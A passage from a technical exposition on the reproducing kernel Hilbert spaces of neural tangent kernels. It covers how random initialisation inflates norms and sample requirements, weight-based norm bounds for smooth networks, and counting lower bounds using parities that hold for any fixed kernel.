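The roughness of the functions in an RKHS depends mainly on how the kernel behaves at nearly identical inputs. The ReLU kernel given earlier, cos θ · (π − θ)/(2π), is close to 1/2 − θ/(2π) at small angles, so it has a sharp peak where the inputs coincide. The Laplace kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖), has the same kind of peak. The Gaussian kernel is flat at its peak, and its space contains only much smoother functions.

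*Deep Neural Tangent Kernel and Laplace Kernel Have the Same RKHS* (Chen and Xu, 2020) proves that, for inputs of length 1, the spaces of the Laplace kernel and the ReLU tangent kernel contain the same functions, however many layers the network has. The proof uses the fact that one kernel's space contains another's exactly when some multiple of the first kernel, minus the second, is itself a kernel. On the sphere both kernels depend only on u = x·x′, so each is a power series in u, and any such series without negative coefficients is a kernel. The sharp peak gives both kernels a term proportional to √(1 − u), so the coefficient of uⁿ shrinks at least as fast as n^(−3/2) in the tangent kernel and at exactly that rate in the Laplace kernel. A large enough multiple of the Laplace kernel therefore has the larger coefficient at every n, which means that its space contains the tangent kernel's.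 Earlier work had proved the opposite inclusion.

*Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (2020), by Bietti and Bach, reached the same conclusion about depth by calculating how fast the kernel's eigenvalues shrink. If deep and shallow networks have the same space, membership in that space cannot explain why depth helps in practice.

Two RKHSs with the same functions have norms within a constant factor of each other, but the constant can depend on depth. When the kernel is rescaled so that k(x, x) = 1, the √(1 − u) term in Chen and Xu's formula for a network with biases is proportional to the number of hidden layers. The norm of a very rapidly varying function is therefore about 3.2 times (√10) smaller with ten hidden layers than with one.

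Networks with one hidden layer and no biases are an exception. ReLU is the sum of z/2 and |z|/2, so such a network computes a linear function plus an even one. In *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, Bietti and Mairal (2019) found that the kernel of such a network has an eigenvalue of zero for every odd degree from 3 upwards. This is why the guarantee by Arora and colleagues covered targets of the form (β·x)^p only for p = 1 and even p. Adding biases or a second hidden layer removes the restriction.

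Apart from this exception, the space is the Sobolev space of order (d + 1)/2, which consists roughly of functions with (d + 1)/2 square-integrable derivatives. Here d is the number of dimensions in which the inputs vary. On a circle, as in the example above, d = 1, so the order is 1 and the eigenvalues shrink like 1/j². For unit-length inputs with 785 coordinates, d = 784 and the order is 392.5.

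### A single neuron

On a circle, the slope of a ReLU unit jumps at two points. The slope's Fourier coefficients therefore shrink like 1/j at frequency j, as a square wave's do, and the unit's own coefficients shrink like 1/j². The squared Sobolev norm of order r multiplies the squared coefficients by j^(2r), which gives terms of size j^(2r − 4). Their sum is finite only if r is below 3/2. The bound on r is the same in higher dimensions, where the slope jumps across a surface.

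A single ReLU unit therefore lies in the space when d = 1, where the required order is 1. When d = 2, the required order is exactly 3/2, and the unit falls just short of it. The shortfall grows with d. A finite sum of units also lies outside the space when d ≥ 2, unless their kinks cancel.

Bietti and Mairal point out that neither finite-width networks nor their linear approximations are in the limiting kernel's space. The linear approximations are rougher than the networks, because the gradient with respect to a unit's incoming weights contains the slope of the ReLU, which jumps. A function with a jump has Sobolev order below 1/2, so linearised networks are outside the space even on a circle.

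This is compatible with the theorem that wide networks learn a function in the space. *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization* (Chen, Li and Lin, 2024) proves that a trained network and its kernel counterpart become arbitrarily close as width grows, at all inputs and throughout training. Closeness of outputs doesn't limit the network's norm, because a wide network can stay within a tiny error of a smooth function while having thousands of small kinks.

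A smoother activation function does not change the outcome, at least if its smoothness is finite. In *Beyond ReLU*, Holzmüller and Schölpple (2026) classify activation functions by the lowest-order derivative that jumps at zero. This is the first derivative for ReLU, leaky ReLU and SELU, and the second for CELU. If it is the q-th derivative, the tangent kernel's space has Sobolev order d/2 + q − 1/2, while a single unit has every order below q + 1/2, by the Fourier argument. Increasing q raises both orders equally, so the unit belongs to the space only if d = 1.

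Tanh has no jump in any derivative, and neither does GELU, which is common in language models. When the network has biases, the spaces of their kernels contain every polynomial and lie inside every Sobolev space, so we cannot tell by counting derivatives whether a tanh or GELU unit belongs to its kernel's space.

### The random start as a Gaussian process

Before training, the output of a wide network at a given input is a sum of many small random contributions. By the central limit theorem, this output is approximately normal, and the outputs at several inputs are approximately jointly normal. A random function whose values are jointly normal at every finite set of inputs is called a Gaussian process. Deep networks also approach a Gaussian process as their width grows. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the factor 1/√m keeps the variance of the output constant as the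 width m grows, so the initial function does not shrink to zero.

The covariance of the process measures how similar the starting outputs are at two inputs. For one hidden layer of ReLU units, suitably scaled, it is

κ(u) = (u(π − arccos u) + √(1 − u²))/π

This is 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs 60 degrees apart and 0.32 for inputs 90 degrees apart. It is itself a kernel, and it is smoother than the tangent kernel. In d dimensions, its i-th eigenvalue shrinks like i^(−(d+3)/d), while the tangent kernel's shrinks like i^(−(d+1)/d).

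These two rates determine how close a random network comes to belonging to the tangent kernel's space, on the graded scale where the squared norm is Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ^s and s = 1 gives the RKHS. On the sphere the two kernels have the same eigenfunctions, and the average squared coefficient of the random function along the i-th of them is the i-th eigenvalue of the covariance. The terms of its squared norm therefore behave like

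i^((s(d + 1) − (d + 3))/d)

and their sum is finite only if the exponent is below −1, which means s < 3/(d + 1). Chen and colleagues prove that the random function belongs to the space of order s with probability 1 when s is below this threshold, and with probability 0 otherwise. Their theorem also covers inputs from a bounded region of ordinary d-dimensional space, if the density of the inputs there is neither zero nor infinite anywhere.

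The threshold is 1.5 on a circle (d = 1), exactly 1 at d = 2, 0.5 at d = 5 and 0.0038 at d = 784. A random network belongs to the RKHS only when the threshold exceeds 1, so only when d = 1. Measured in derivatives, the threshold is 3/2 in every dimension, the same as for a single kink. Holzmüller and Schölpple obtain this figure by a different method that works for d = 1 and 2. Random networks are therefore no rougher in high dimensions, but membership in the RKHS requires more derivatives as d grows.

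### The cost in training data

Training a kernel method from an initial function f₀ towards a target f* gives the same error at every moment as training it from zero towards f* − f₀. The method therefore has to learn −f₀, which is random, as well as f*. No matter how smooth f* is, f* − f₀ is as rough as f₀.

For a network that starts at zero and has a target of order s, stopping at the right time gives a mean squared error that shrinks like n^(−s(d+1)/(s(d+1)+d)). At s = 1 in high dimensions this is close to n^(−1/2). A random start limits the effective s to 3/(d + 1), and the rate becomes

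n^(−3/(d+3))

Chen and colleagues show that the error can shrink at nearly this rate. They also prove that, for noisy labels and inputs spread evenly over a sphere, no stopping time that increases with n gives a faster rate. The table shows how much extra data is needed to halve the error at each rate.

| Input dimension d | Exponent with a random start | Data to halve the error, random start | Data to halve the error, zero start and s = 1 |
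|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.375 | 6.3 times | 3.6 times |
| 10 | 0.23 | 20 times | 3.8 times |
| 784 | 0.0038 | 10⁷⁹ times | 4 times |

Chen and colleagues tested the prediction at d = 5 and d = 10. The target was the square of the sum of the input coordinates, which is very smooth, plus noise with standard deviation 0.2. They trained networks with one hidden layer and 20 units per training example, starting either from a standard random initialisation or from zero, and recorded the lowest test error each reached during training. Averaged over 20 trials, the logarithm of the error fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of n, and faster for the networks that started at zero. The range of sample sizes was narrow because the width had to grow with n. The experiment supports the theory in low dimensions, where the predicted difference is modest.

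### How smooth real labels are

Chen and colleagues also estimated the order s of the labels in three standard image collections. They took 3,000 images from each, computed the eigenvectors of the tangent kernel matrix for a network with one hidden layer, and fitted a power law to the rate at which the labels' components along those eigenvectors shrink. They report an order of 0.40 for MNIST, 0.22 for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and 0.09 for CIFAR-10. The order of a randomly initialised network is about 0.004 for the first two and 0.001 for CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 coordinates.

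Since the labels are much smoother than the randomly initialised network, kernel theory predicts that random initialisation should ruin generalisation on these images. Ordinary networks are initialised randomly and generalise well, so Chen and colleagues infer that the theory is limited as an explanation of the networks' success. They did not test this by training networks on the images from both kinds of initialisation.

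All three estimates are below 1, which, taken at face value, means that the target functions themselves lie outside the RKHS. Vakili and colleagues assume the opposite in their bounds. If the target has no finite norm, the norm of the minimum-norm interpolant has no upper bound, even when the labels contain no noise.

As a rough estimate, suppose n examples determine about the first n coefficients of the target. Then in high dimensions the interpolant's norm grows like n^((1−s)/2), and the norm-based bound shrinks like n^(−s/2). Halving the bound would take about 32 times as much data for MNIST and about five million times as much for CIFAR-10.

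There is a reason to doubt the literal claim about membership. If no image of a 3 comes within some fixed distance of an image of an 8, an infinitely differentiable function can equal +1 on all the 3s and −1 on all the 8s. This function is in the space, though its norm may be extremely large. A power law fitted to 3,000 images cannot distinguish an infinite norm from a very large finite one, but both have the same effect on the bound at ordinary sample sizes.

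### The network's own kernel

The empirical tangent kernel of a finite network also defines an RKHS, as *Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, and here membership is easy to prove. ReLU is homogeneous, in the terminology of *On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (2019): multiplying its input by a positive number λ multiplies its output by λ. In a network with L layers of weights and no biases, multiplying every weight by λ therefore multiplies the output by λ once per layer:

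f(λw, x) = λ^L f(w, x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to λ and setting λ = 1 gives

⟨w, ∇f(w, x)⟩ = L f(w, x)

The network's output is thus the inner product of the fixed vector w/L with the gradient features. By definition, such a function lies in the empirical tangent kernel's space, with norm at most ‖w‖/L.

This doesn't contradict the results about the limiting kernel, because the bound grows with width. A network with 784 inputs, 10,000 hidden units and starting weights of variance 1 has 7.85 million weights, so ‖w‖ is about 2,800 and the bound is about 1,400. Using the output layer alone gives a smaller bound. The network is linear in its output weights, so its norm is at most the Euclidean length of the output weight vector, which is about 100 here and grows like √m. This bound also applies to networks with hidden-layer biases and to other activation functions, if the output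 layer is linear and has no bias.

For d of 2 or more, both the norm and the bound on it must grow without limit as the width increases. If the norm stayed below some fixed number, the limiting random function would have a norm below that number in the limiting kernel's space. But by the theorem of Chen and colleagues, this function has no finite norm there.

Changing the scaling convention does not avoid the problem. Practitioners usually put the factor 1/√m into the starting weights, and *A Gaussian Process View on Observation Noise and Initialization in Wide Neural Networks* (2025) describes how this convention relates to the tangent-kernel scaling. Under this convention, the output weights have length of order 1, but k(x, x) grows in proportion to m. The generalisation bound contains the norm multiplied by the typical size of √k(x, x), and this product still grows like √m.

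The homogeneity argument holds at any weights, so every trained ReLU network without biases lies in the space of its tangent kernel at the trained weights, which *Properties of the After Kernel* (Long, 2021) calls the after-kernel. That kernel depends on the training data, so the norm by itself gives no guarantee.

### Realistic sample sizes

The rate n^(−3/(d+3)) describes what happens as n goes to infinity with d fixed. At d = 784 no dataset comes close to that limit, and the covariance formula gives a better idea of how much harm the random initial function does in practice. For inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, the coefficient of u^k in the power series of κ(u) is approximately the share of the initial function's variance in components of degree k. The constant component has 32% of the variance, the linear components 50%, the quadratic ones 16%, and everything else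 about 2%.

The initial function has only 785 linear components, so several thousand examples are enough to learn and remove them. It also has more than 300,000 quadratic components, most of which remain when the number of examples is well below that. A network trained on 10,000 examples would keep up to 18% of the initial function's variance. If that variance is 1, keeping 18% of it leaves a random error with standard deviation 0.43. With labels of +1 and −1 and no other errors, this would reverse about one prediction in a hundred.

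That is noticeably worse, but not nearly as bad as the asymptotic rate suggests. If the error followed that rate as a power law from n = 1, it would fall by only 4% by n = 60,000.

Real images should be easier, because they vary in far fewer ways than their number of pixels allows. If the inputs lie on a smooth lower-dimensional surface, the surface's dimension replaces d in the formula. With 15 dimensions, halving the error takes 64 times as much data instead of 10⁷⁹ times.

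The start does much more damage to the norm. Averaged over random starts, the squared norm of the learned change, (y − f₀)ᵀK⁻¹(y − f₀), equals

yᵀK⁻¹y + tr(K⁻¹Σ)

where Σ is the matrix of starting covariances between the training inputs and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The second term is the price of cancelling the start at the training points, and it is the same for all labels. For large n it grows like n^(1−2/d) when d is above 2, which is almost in proportion to n in high dimensions.

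For a network with one hidden layer and both layers trained, and 10,000 inputs spread evenly over the sphere with d = 784, the second term is about 2,800, so the norm is typically at least 53. Since k(x, x) is 2 for this network, the norm-based bound is about 1.5, which is uninformative even if the labels are trivially easy to fit. A random start may therefore reduce a kernel-regime network's accuracy only slightly while making the bound useless.

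### Starting from zero

Mirrored initialisation removes the problem at its source. In the version that Chen and colleagues describe, the network is

f = (f₁ − f₂)/√2

where f₁ and f₂ start as identical networks. Their outputs cancel, but their gradients do not, because they belong to separate sets of weights. The tangent kernel of f is the average of two identical kernels, so the starting kernel is unchanged. During training the two halves receive gradients of opposite sign and move apart.

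Theorists have relied on this device partly because a random starting function complicates the proofs. *On Generalization in Bilevel Least Squares with Overparameterized Neural Networks* still uses it, pairing hidden units so that their starting outputs cancel. This doubles the number of weights, and the resulting theorems don't directly apply to ordinary networks, whose starting functions are random.

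Keeping a copy of the initial network and subtracting its output has the same effect. The trained function is then f(w, x) − f(w₀, x), which starts at zero and has the same gradients with respect to w as f. Averaging the outputs of many independently initialised networks also works approximately. With 100 networks, the random initialisations contribute a hundredth as much to the mean squared error as they do with one.

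Scaling down the network's output shrinks the starting function, but at a fixed width, scaling it down far enough takes the network out of the kernel regime. Multiplying the output by 0.1 reduces both the starting function and the gradient to a tenth of their size. The weights then have to move ten times as far to fit the same labels and, by the curvature estimate for wide networks, the network must be about 100 times as wide to stay equally close to its linear approximation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), who map the training regimes of networks with one hidden layer, likewise describe kernel regression as the behaviour in one range of initialisation scales.

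## Upper bounds for smooth networks with small weights

Because of its kink, a ReLU unit is not in the tangent kernel's space in all but the lowest dimension. For networks with smooth activation functions, theorists have found other fixed kernels whose spaces contain the whole network, and they can bound its norm using only the weights. The bound is modest for small weights, but for common activation functions it grows at least exponentially with the size of the weights, and much faster with depth.

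### The norm of one neuron

Take inputs of length at most 1 and the kernel k(x, y) = 1/(2 − ⟨x, y⟩), which expands as a geometric series:

k(x, y) = Σ ⟨x, y⟩^j / 2^(j+1), for j = 0, 1, 2, …

Each power ⟨x, y⟩^j is an inner product between the list of all products of j coordinates of x and the same list for y. The features of x are therefore all products of its coordinates, with each product of j coordinates scaled by 2^(−(j+1)/2).

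Now take a neuron σ(⟨w, x⟩) whose activation function has a power series σ(u) = Σ aⱼu^j. It is linear in these features. The coefficient of each degree-j feature is aⱼ times the matching product of coordinates of w, times 2^((j+1)/2) to undo the scaling. Adding up the squares gives

‖σ(⟨w, ·⟩)‖² = Σ aⱼ² 2^(j+1) ‖w‖^(2j)

This is exact on the unit ball, because no coefficient vector with a smaller norm produces the same function. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Sridharan (2010), in *Learning Kernel-Based Halfspaces with the Zero-One Loss*, made the same calculation for a kernel twice as large.

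For σ = sin, the coefficients are ±1/j! for odd j and zero for even j. Since k(x, x) is at most 1, the main term of the norm-based bound is 2B/√n. Reducing this term to 0.2 requires 100B² examples.

| Weight norm ‖w‖ | Squared kernel norm | Kernel norm B | Examples for a bound of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4 | 2.1 | 440 |
| 3 | 670 | 26 | 67,000 |
| 10 | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 380,000 | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

The neuron in the last row goes through only about three full waves across the ball. But each unit added to ‖w‖ multiplies the squared norm, and so the number of examples, by about 17.

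The choice of kernel accounts for part of this sample requirement. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues work with the family 1/(1 − ν⟨x, y⟩) and set ν = 1/2 for simplicity, but note that other values may do better. With ν = 0.9, the number of examples in the last row falls to about 6 × 10¹⁰, some 230 times fewer than with ν = 1/2. The growth remains exponential for every ν below 1.

For a hidden layer Σ vᵢσ(⟨wᵢ, x⟩), the network's norm is at most the sum over units of |vᵢ| times the norm of unit i. For units of equal norm, this bound depends on the total size of the output weights, not on the number of units. The bound can be loose. Suppose 100 sine units have weight vectors of length 3 at right angles to one another, and the network averages their outputs. The bound is 26, but the exact norm is 2.6 because the units are also orthogonal in the kernel's space.

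### Several layers

The feature vector of x has length √k(x, x), which is at most 1. It therefore lies in a unit ball itself, and one can apply the kernel again to the features:

K₁(x, y) = 1/(2 − ⟨x, y⟩), K₂(x, y) = 1/(2 − K₁(x, y)), and so on.

A unit in the second hidden layer applies σ to a weighted sum of first-layer outputs. That sum equals ⟨v, φ(x)⟩ for some vector v, where φ is the feature map of K₁, so the formula for one neuron applies with v in place of w. The norm from one layer is thus used as the weight length in the formula for the next.

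The bound on the norm grows very quickly with each added layer. Suppose the units use sine activations, the first-layer weight vectors have length 1, and the absolute values of the weights into each later unit add up to 1. The bound is then 2.1 with one hidden layer, 8.1 with two, and 26,000 with three. With four, it has about 16,000 digits.

Zhang, Lee and Jordan (2015), in *ℓ1-regularized Neural Networks are Improperly Learnable in Polynomial Time*, built a learning algorithm, the recursive kernel method, on this argument. They consider networks with k hidden layers and inputs of length at most 1. The weight vector into each first-layer unit has length at most L, and the absolute values of the weights into each later unit sum to at most L. If σ has a suitable power series, every such network lies in the space of K_k, and its norm is at most a bound F(k, L) that does not depend on the number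 of units.

The algorithm solves a convex problem instead of training a network. It finds the function with the lowest training loss among those of norm at most B in the kernel's space. If B = F(k, L) and the number of examples is of order B² log(1/δ)/ε², then with probability 1 − δ the function's expected loss is at most ε above that of the best network in the class. This holds for any distribution of the data.

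The norm depends heavily on the activation function. For σ(u) = u², it grows polynomially in L at any fixed depth, like L³ with one hidden layer and L³¹ with four. Zhang, Lee and Jordan also consider a smooth step built from the error function, (1 + erf(√π u))/2, which looks much like the usual sigmoid. Its norm is finite at every weight size, but the squared norm grows roughly like exp(4π‖w‖²). A single erf unit with a weight norm of 3 has a squared norm of about 10⁴⁵, compared with 670 for the sine.

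In experiments the method did much better than one would expect from these figures. Trained on 10,000 MNIST images with B set to 100, it misclassified 3.31% of test images using K₁ and 3.08% using K₄. A fully connected network with 500 hidden units misclassified 4.98%, and LeNet5, an early convolutional network, 2.08%. On rotated digits, K₄ had the lowest error, 8.78% against 9.27% for LeNet5. On digits with pictures in the background, LeNet5 did much better, with an error of 9.35% against 22.13% for the method.

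These results concern the kernel method and do not measure the norm of any trained network. The theory does not explain these results either. With B = 100 and 10,000 examples, the norm-based bound is 2, which is uninformative, and a ball of radius 100 is far too small to contain the four-layer networks that the theorem covers.

### ReLU and steep sigmoids

Every function in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space of the kernel 1/(2 − ⟨x, y⟩) is a convergent power series on the ball, so it has derivatives of all orders. ReLU has a kink, so it is not in the space, even for one-dimensional inputs. Zhang, Lee and Jordan replace it with a smoothed version whose norm is finite but grows about as fast as the norm of the error-function step.

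A sigmoid unit is smooth but can still lie outside the space if its weights are too large. The power series of the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−u)) converges only for |u| < π, because the function is undefined at the imaginary numbers ±πi, where its denominator is zero. The sum in the norm formula is finite only if the series converges somewhat beyond √2·‖w‖, so a logistic unit is in the space only if ‖w‖ is below π/√2, or about 2.2. For tanh the limit is about 1.1.

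Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues get round this by approximation. They want to learn halfspaces, classifiers that give one label on each side of a flat boundary, and they soften the jump at the boundary into a sigmoid of slope L. A polynomial of sufficiently high degree comes within ε of the sigmoid, and any polynomial has a finite norm in this space. For L of at least 3, they show that a squared norm of

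2L⁴ + exp(7L·ln(2L/ε) + 3)

is enough. The exponent is roughly proportional to L, whereas the error-function step, which belongs to the space exactly, has an exponent proportional to L².

With L = 3 and ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 4 × 10³⁸, and their guarantee at 95% confidence requires more than 10⁴⁴ examples. They say the constants are far from the best possible and that in practice one would choose the norm limit by cross-validation.

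A function with a huge kernel norm may still be learnable from relatively few examples. About 24,000 would give the same accuracy if one could search directly for the sigmoid unit with the lowest training error, according to another theorem in the same paper. The kernel method needs so many more because the smallest ball that contains the sigmoids also contains a vast number of other functions.

The direct search, however, is computationally hard. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no algorithm can learn these units in time polynomial in L, 1/ε and 1/δ, assuming that a certain lattice problem from cryptography has no polynomial-time solution. Zhang, Lee and Jordan prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer and any activation function resembling a sigmoid or a ReLU. These results also limit kernels. If an efficiently computable kernel gave all the units in the first result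 norms polynomial in L, solving the convex problem in its space would learn them in polynomial time, which that result rules out.

### Activation functions that match the kernel

The norm can stay bounded as depth increases. With the activation function σ(u) = 1/(2 − u), a unit is the kernel function k(w, ·), and its squared norm is 1/(2 − ‖w‖²). If ‖w‖ = 1, the norm is 1, and repeating the calculation with a weight length of 1 at each later layer gives a norm of 1 at any depth. But the norm becomes infinite when ‖w‖ reaches √2.

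Bietti and Mairal prove a general version for convolutional networks in *Group Invariance, Stability to Deformations, and Complexity of Deep Convolutional Representations* (2017). Their kernel is structured like such a network. At each layer, it takes small patches of the image, applies a kernel to them and averages over neighbouring positions. Its space contains convolutional networks with the same structure and certain smooth activation functions, including a close approximation to ReLU. A network's norm in this space is at most a nested function of its layers' spectral norms, except that the first layer contributes the square root of the sum of its squared weights. A matrix's spectral norm is the most by which it can stretch a vector. The bound again does not depend on the number of weights. If the activation function matches the kernel and all these layer norms are at most 1, the network's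 norm is at most 1.

*Action at a Distance* (Bouhsine, 2026) proposes a network in which every hidden unit is a kernel function of the form (⟨w, x⟩ + b)²/(‖x − w‖² + ε), which depends on both the input's direction and its distance from w. For a single layer with output weights α and shared values of b and ε, the squared norm is exactly αᵀKα, where K is the matrix of kernel values between the units' centres. For deeper networks, one can either fix the trained lower layers and measure the top layer's norm in a space that depends on them, or use a single larger space, fixed before training, that contains all networks within given limits on the weights. The norm-based bound applies directly only to the second option.

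### Penalising the norm

If a small norm helps generalisation, one can try to make it small during training. In *A Kernel Perspective for Regularizing Deep Neural Networks*, Bietti, Mialon and colleagues (2018) did this with the convolutional kernel. They could not compute the norm, because evaluating the kernel is intractable, so they bounded it from above and below.

For the lower bounds, they used the fact that this kernel never places two images further apart than their ordinary Euclidean distance. The earlier inequality for kernel distance then gives

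|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖x − x′‖

The RKHS norm of f is at least the largest gradient norm of f with respect to its input, and at least the largest change in f that an input perturbation of length 1 can cause. The upper bound comes from the spectral norms of the weight matrices. Bietti and colleagues penalized the lower bounds in the training loss, limited the spectral norms directly, or did both.

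They tested the methods where data were scarce. The table gives the test accuracy, in per cent, of two standard convolutional networks on CIFAR-10. The networks were trained without data augmentation, which adds shifted and mirrored copies of the images. "Weight decay" is the usual penalty on the squared weights.

| Training images and network | Weight decay | Gradient penalty | Gradient penalty and spectral limit |
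|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, VGG-11 | 43.95 | 46.37 | 46.80 |
| 1,000, ResNet-18 | 37.09 | 44.97 | 44.92 |
| 5,000, VGG-11 | 58.56 | 60.17 | 63.74 |
| 5,000, ResNet-18 | 53.33 | 57.92 | 57.56 |

Augmentation reduced the benefit. With 5,000 augmented images, the combination in the last column did slightly worse than weight decay (72.31% against 72.80% for VGG-11). When Bietti and colleagues repeated the comparison on ten random subsets, the gradient penalty alone beat weight decay in all eight settings, with p-values of 0.007 or less. They tuned the penalties on 10,000 further labelled images, which would not be available when data is scarce, but the gains were similar when they tuned on 1,000.

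The improvements were larger on other data. With 300 MNIST digits, penalising the effect of perturbations raised accuracy from 89.32% to 94.17%. The average score (out of 1) on 51 tasks of recognising related proteins from 100 sequences each rose from 0.432 with weight decay to 0.577 with the perturbation penalty, and to 0.631 with the spectral limit added.

This is good evidence that reducing these quantities helps when data are scarce. It is weaker evidence about kernels, since a network that reacts less to small changes in its input might generalise better for reasons unrelated to any RKHS. The networks used ordinary ReLU units, so they were not in the kernel's space, and Bietti and colleagues hoped that the smooth approximation was close enough. The penalties improved on standard training, so standard training evidently did not keep the norm as low as would have been useful.

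The gap between the lower and upper bounds on the norm can also be wide. In networks trained with PGD, a common method for resisting adversarial perturbations, the product of spectral norms rose while the lower bound fell. Bietti and colleagues suggest that such networks may be stable near the training images but have a large norm overall.

### Weight norms in trained networks

Networks with the same accuracy can have very different weight norms. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) trained two fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 that both reached about 45% accuracy. They trained one with the common optimiser AdamW and weight decay, and the other with a newer optimiser, Muon, and a cap on the spectral norms. The product of the layers' spectral norms, suitably rescaled, limits how much the output can change per unit change in the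 input. This product was 7,618.8 for the AdamW network and 15.2 for the Muon network, which was also more robust to adversarial perturbations.

Keeping the limit small made a language model less accurate. A transformer with 145 million weights and a limit below 10 predicted 21.2% of the next tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained baseline. To match the baseline, Newhouse and colleagues had to let the limit rise to 10²⁶⁴. The model came nowhere near this worst case on a batch of 393,000 tokens, where its largest internal activation was 160, compared with 148,480 for the baseline. A network can therefore have a huge product of layer norms and still behave moderately on real data, and its kernel norm may be much smaller than the product suggests.

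Bounds built from weight norms have mostly failed as guarantees. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) describes them as generally vacuous, sometimes negatively correlated with generalisation, and in other cases impossible to compute. *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks* (2025) traces part of the problem to bounds that multiply the layers' Frobenius norms (the root of the sum of squared weights). Even if every spectral norm is 1, such a bound may require about r^L examples for a network with L layers of rank r, or a hundred million for four layers of rank 100. Using spectral norms reduces this dependence, but the paper still finds the resulting bounds vacuous by large margins. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) points out that theory also cannot evaluate the bounds before training, because they depend on the weight norms after training, which nobody can yet derive mathematically.

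Measuring from the starting weights helps, as it did in the kernel regime. *Towards Initialization-dependent and Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Overparameterized Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) studies a "path norm" for networks with one hidden layer, which adds up the products of each unit's incoming and outgoing weights. In trained networks, the version measured from initialisation was much smaller than the standard one and hardly changed with width. For deep networks, *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) derives a bound that uses the whole spectrum of the network's learned features, and shows it can be exponentially tighter than a product of spectral norms. Both bounds use information about the trained network that a product of layer norms discards, and neither is a norm in a fixed RKHS.

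## Lower bounds that hold for any fixed kernel

The bounds in the previous section are large partly because of the kernels they use. A better kernel might give the same networks much smaller norms, but a short counting argument limits how much smaller. For any N mutually uncorrelated functions, a kernel chosen in advance gives at least one of them a squared norm of N or more. Small networks can compute every function in some such families with N in the millions. It is less clear whether gradient training finds these functions or whether practical tasks require them.

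### The counting argument

Take a kernel with k(x, x) at most 1 and a distribution P for the inputs, and write E for an average over inputs from P. Let f₁, …, f_N be orthonormal functions, which means that each has mean square 1 and the product of any two averages to zero. Define the energy of a function f under the kernel as

q(f) = ‖E[f(x)φ(x)]‖² = E[f(x) k(x, x′) f(x′)]

where φ is the feature map and x and x′ are independent. For an eigenfunction of the kernel, the energy is the eigenvalue.

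The energies of the N functions add up to at most 1. To see this, take a single feature φⱼ. The average E[fᵢ(x)φⱼ(x)] is the component of φⱼ along fᵢ, and because the fᵢ are orthonormal, the squares of these components add up to at most E[φⱼ(x)²]. Summing over all the features gives

q(f₁) + … + q(f_N) ≤ E[k(x, x)] ≤ 1

At least one of the functions therefore has energy at most 1/N. Call it f. If f is in the RKHS, then f(x) = ⟨w, φ(x)⟩ for some w of length ‖f‖, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

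1 = E[f(x)²] = ⟨w, E[f(x)φ(x)]⟩ ≤ ‖f‖·√q(f) ≤ ‖f‖/√N

so ‖f‖² is at least N. If f is outside the RKHS, it has no finite norm at all.

The same inequalities show that at most B² of the N functions can have norm B or less, because each such function has energy at least 1/B². No better bound is possible in general. If the functions take only the values +1 and −1, the kernel that averages fᵢ(x)fᵢ(x′) over all N of them has k(x, x) = 1 and gives each function a squared norm of exactly N.

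Parities are a convenient example. Let the input be 100 bits, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the parity of a set of bits be their product. Every parity has mean square 1. The product of two different parities is the parity of the bits that belong to only one of the two sets, which averages to zero. There are 75,287,520 parities of 5 bits out of 100, so every fixed kernel gives at least one of them a norm of 8,677 or more. Reducing the norm-based bound to 0.2 for that parity would take 7.5 billion examples.

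A network with five hidden units computes any of these parities exactly. If s is the sum of the five chosen bits and r is the ReLU function, the parity is

−1 + r(s + 5) − 2r(s + 3) + 2r(s + 1) − 2r(s − 1) + 2r(s − 3)

The argument covers both the limiting tangent kernel and the empirical tangent kernel at the starting weights, since neither depends on the labels. If k(x, x) exceeds 1, the norm can be smaller, but the norm times the root mean square feature length is still at least √N. For a fully connected network, reordering the bits doesn't change the limiting kernel, so all 75 million parities have the same large norm.

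The argument does not apply to a kernel chosen with knowledge of the parity, such as the one-function kernel. It also need not apply to the tangent kernel at the trained weights. Malach, Kamath and colleagues (2021) point out in *Quantifying the Benefit of Using Differentiable Learning over Tangent Kernels* that this kernel always allows predictions as good as the trained network's.

### Approximate representation

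A function can have a very large norm and still lie close to one with a small norm, as the square wave on the circle does. The nearby function is good enough for learning, so a bound on exact representation doesn't show that learning requires a large norm.

The energy also controls approximation. Suppose a function g of norm B approximates the expensive parity f. The correlation E[g(x)f(x)] is at most B·√q(f), and therefore at most B/√N. It follows that, for B up to √N, the mean squared error satisfies

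E[(g(x) − f(x))²] ≥ (1 − B/√N)²

Always predicting zero gives an error of 1. A function of norm 100 has an error of at least 0.97, and one of norm 1,000 at least 0.78.

One might still hope that a kernel method succeeds with a large norm, since a large norm only makes the upper bound on the generalisation gap uninformative. Kamath, Montasser and Srebro (2020), in *Approximate is Good Enough*, rule this out for the squared loss by counting dimensions instead of norms. A model that is linear in p features can produce only a p-dimensional space of functions. The best approximation to each fᵢ is its projection onto that space, and the squared lengths of the N projections add up to at most p. The average error over the N functions is therefore at least

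1 − p/N

This holds for features of any kind, with coefficients of any size, and for random features too if we average over the draw.

A kernel method trained on n examples outputs a combination of the n functions k(xᵢ, ·), so it is a model with n features. There are 75 million parities of 5 bits, and any fixed kernel needs at least 37.6 million examples to bring the average error over them down to one half. With a million examples, the average error is at least 0.987. These bounds hold however we measure the norm of the learned function. The labels contain no noise, and about 40 examples would almost certainly identify the right parity if one could test all 75 million against them.

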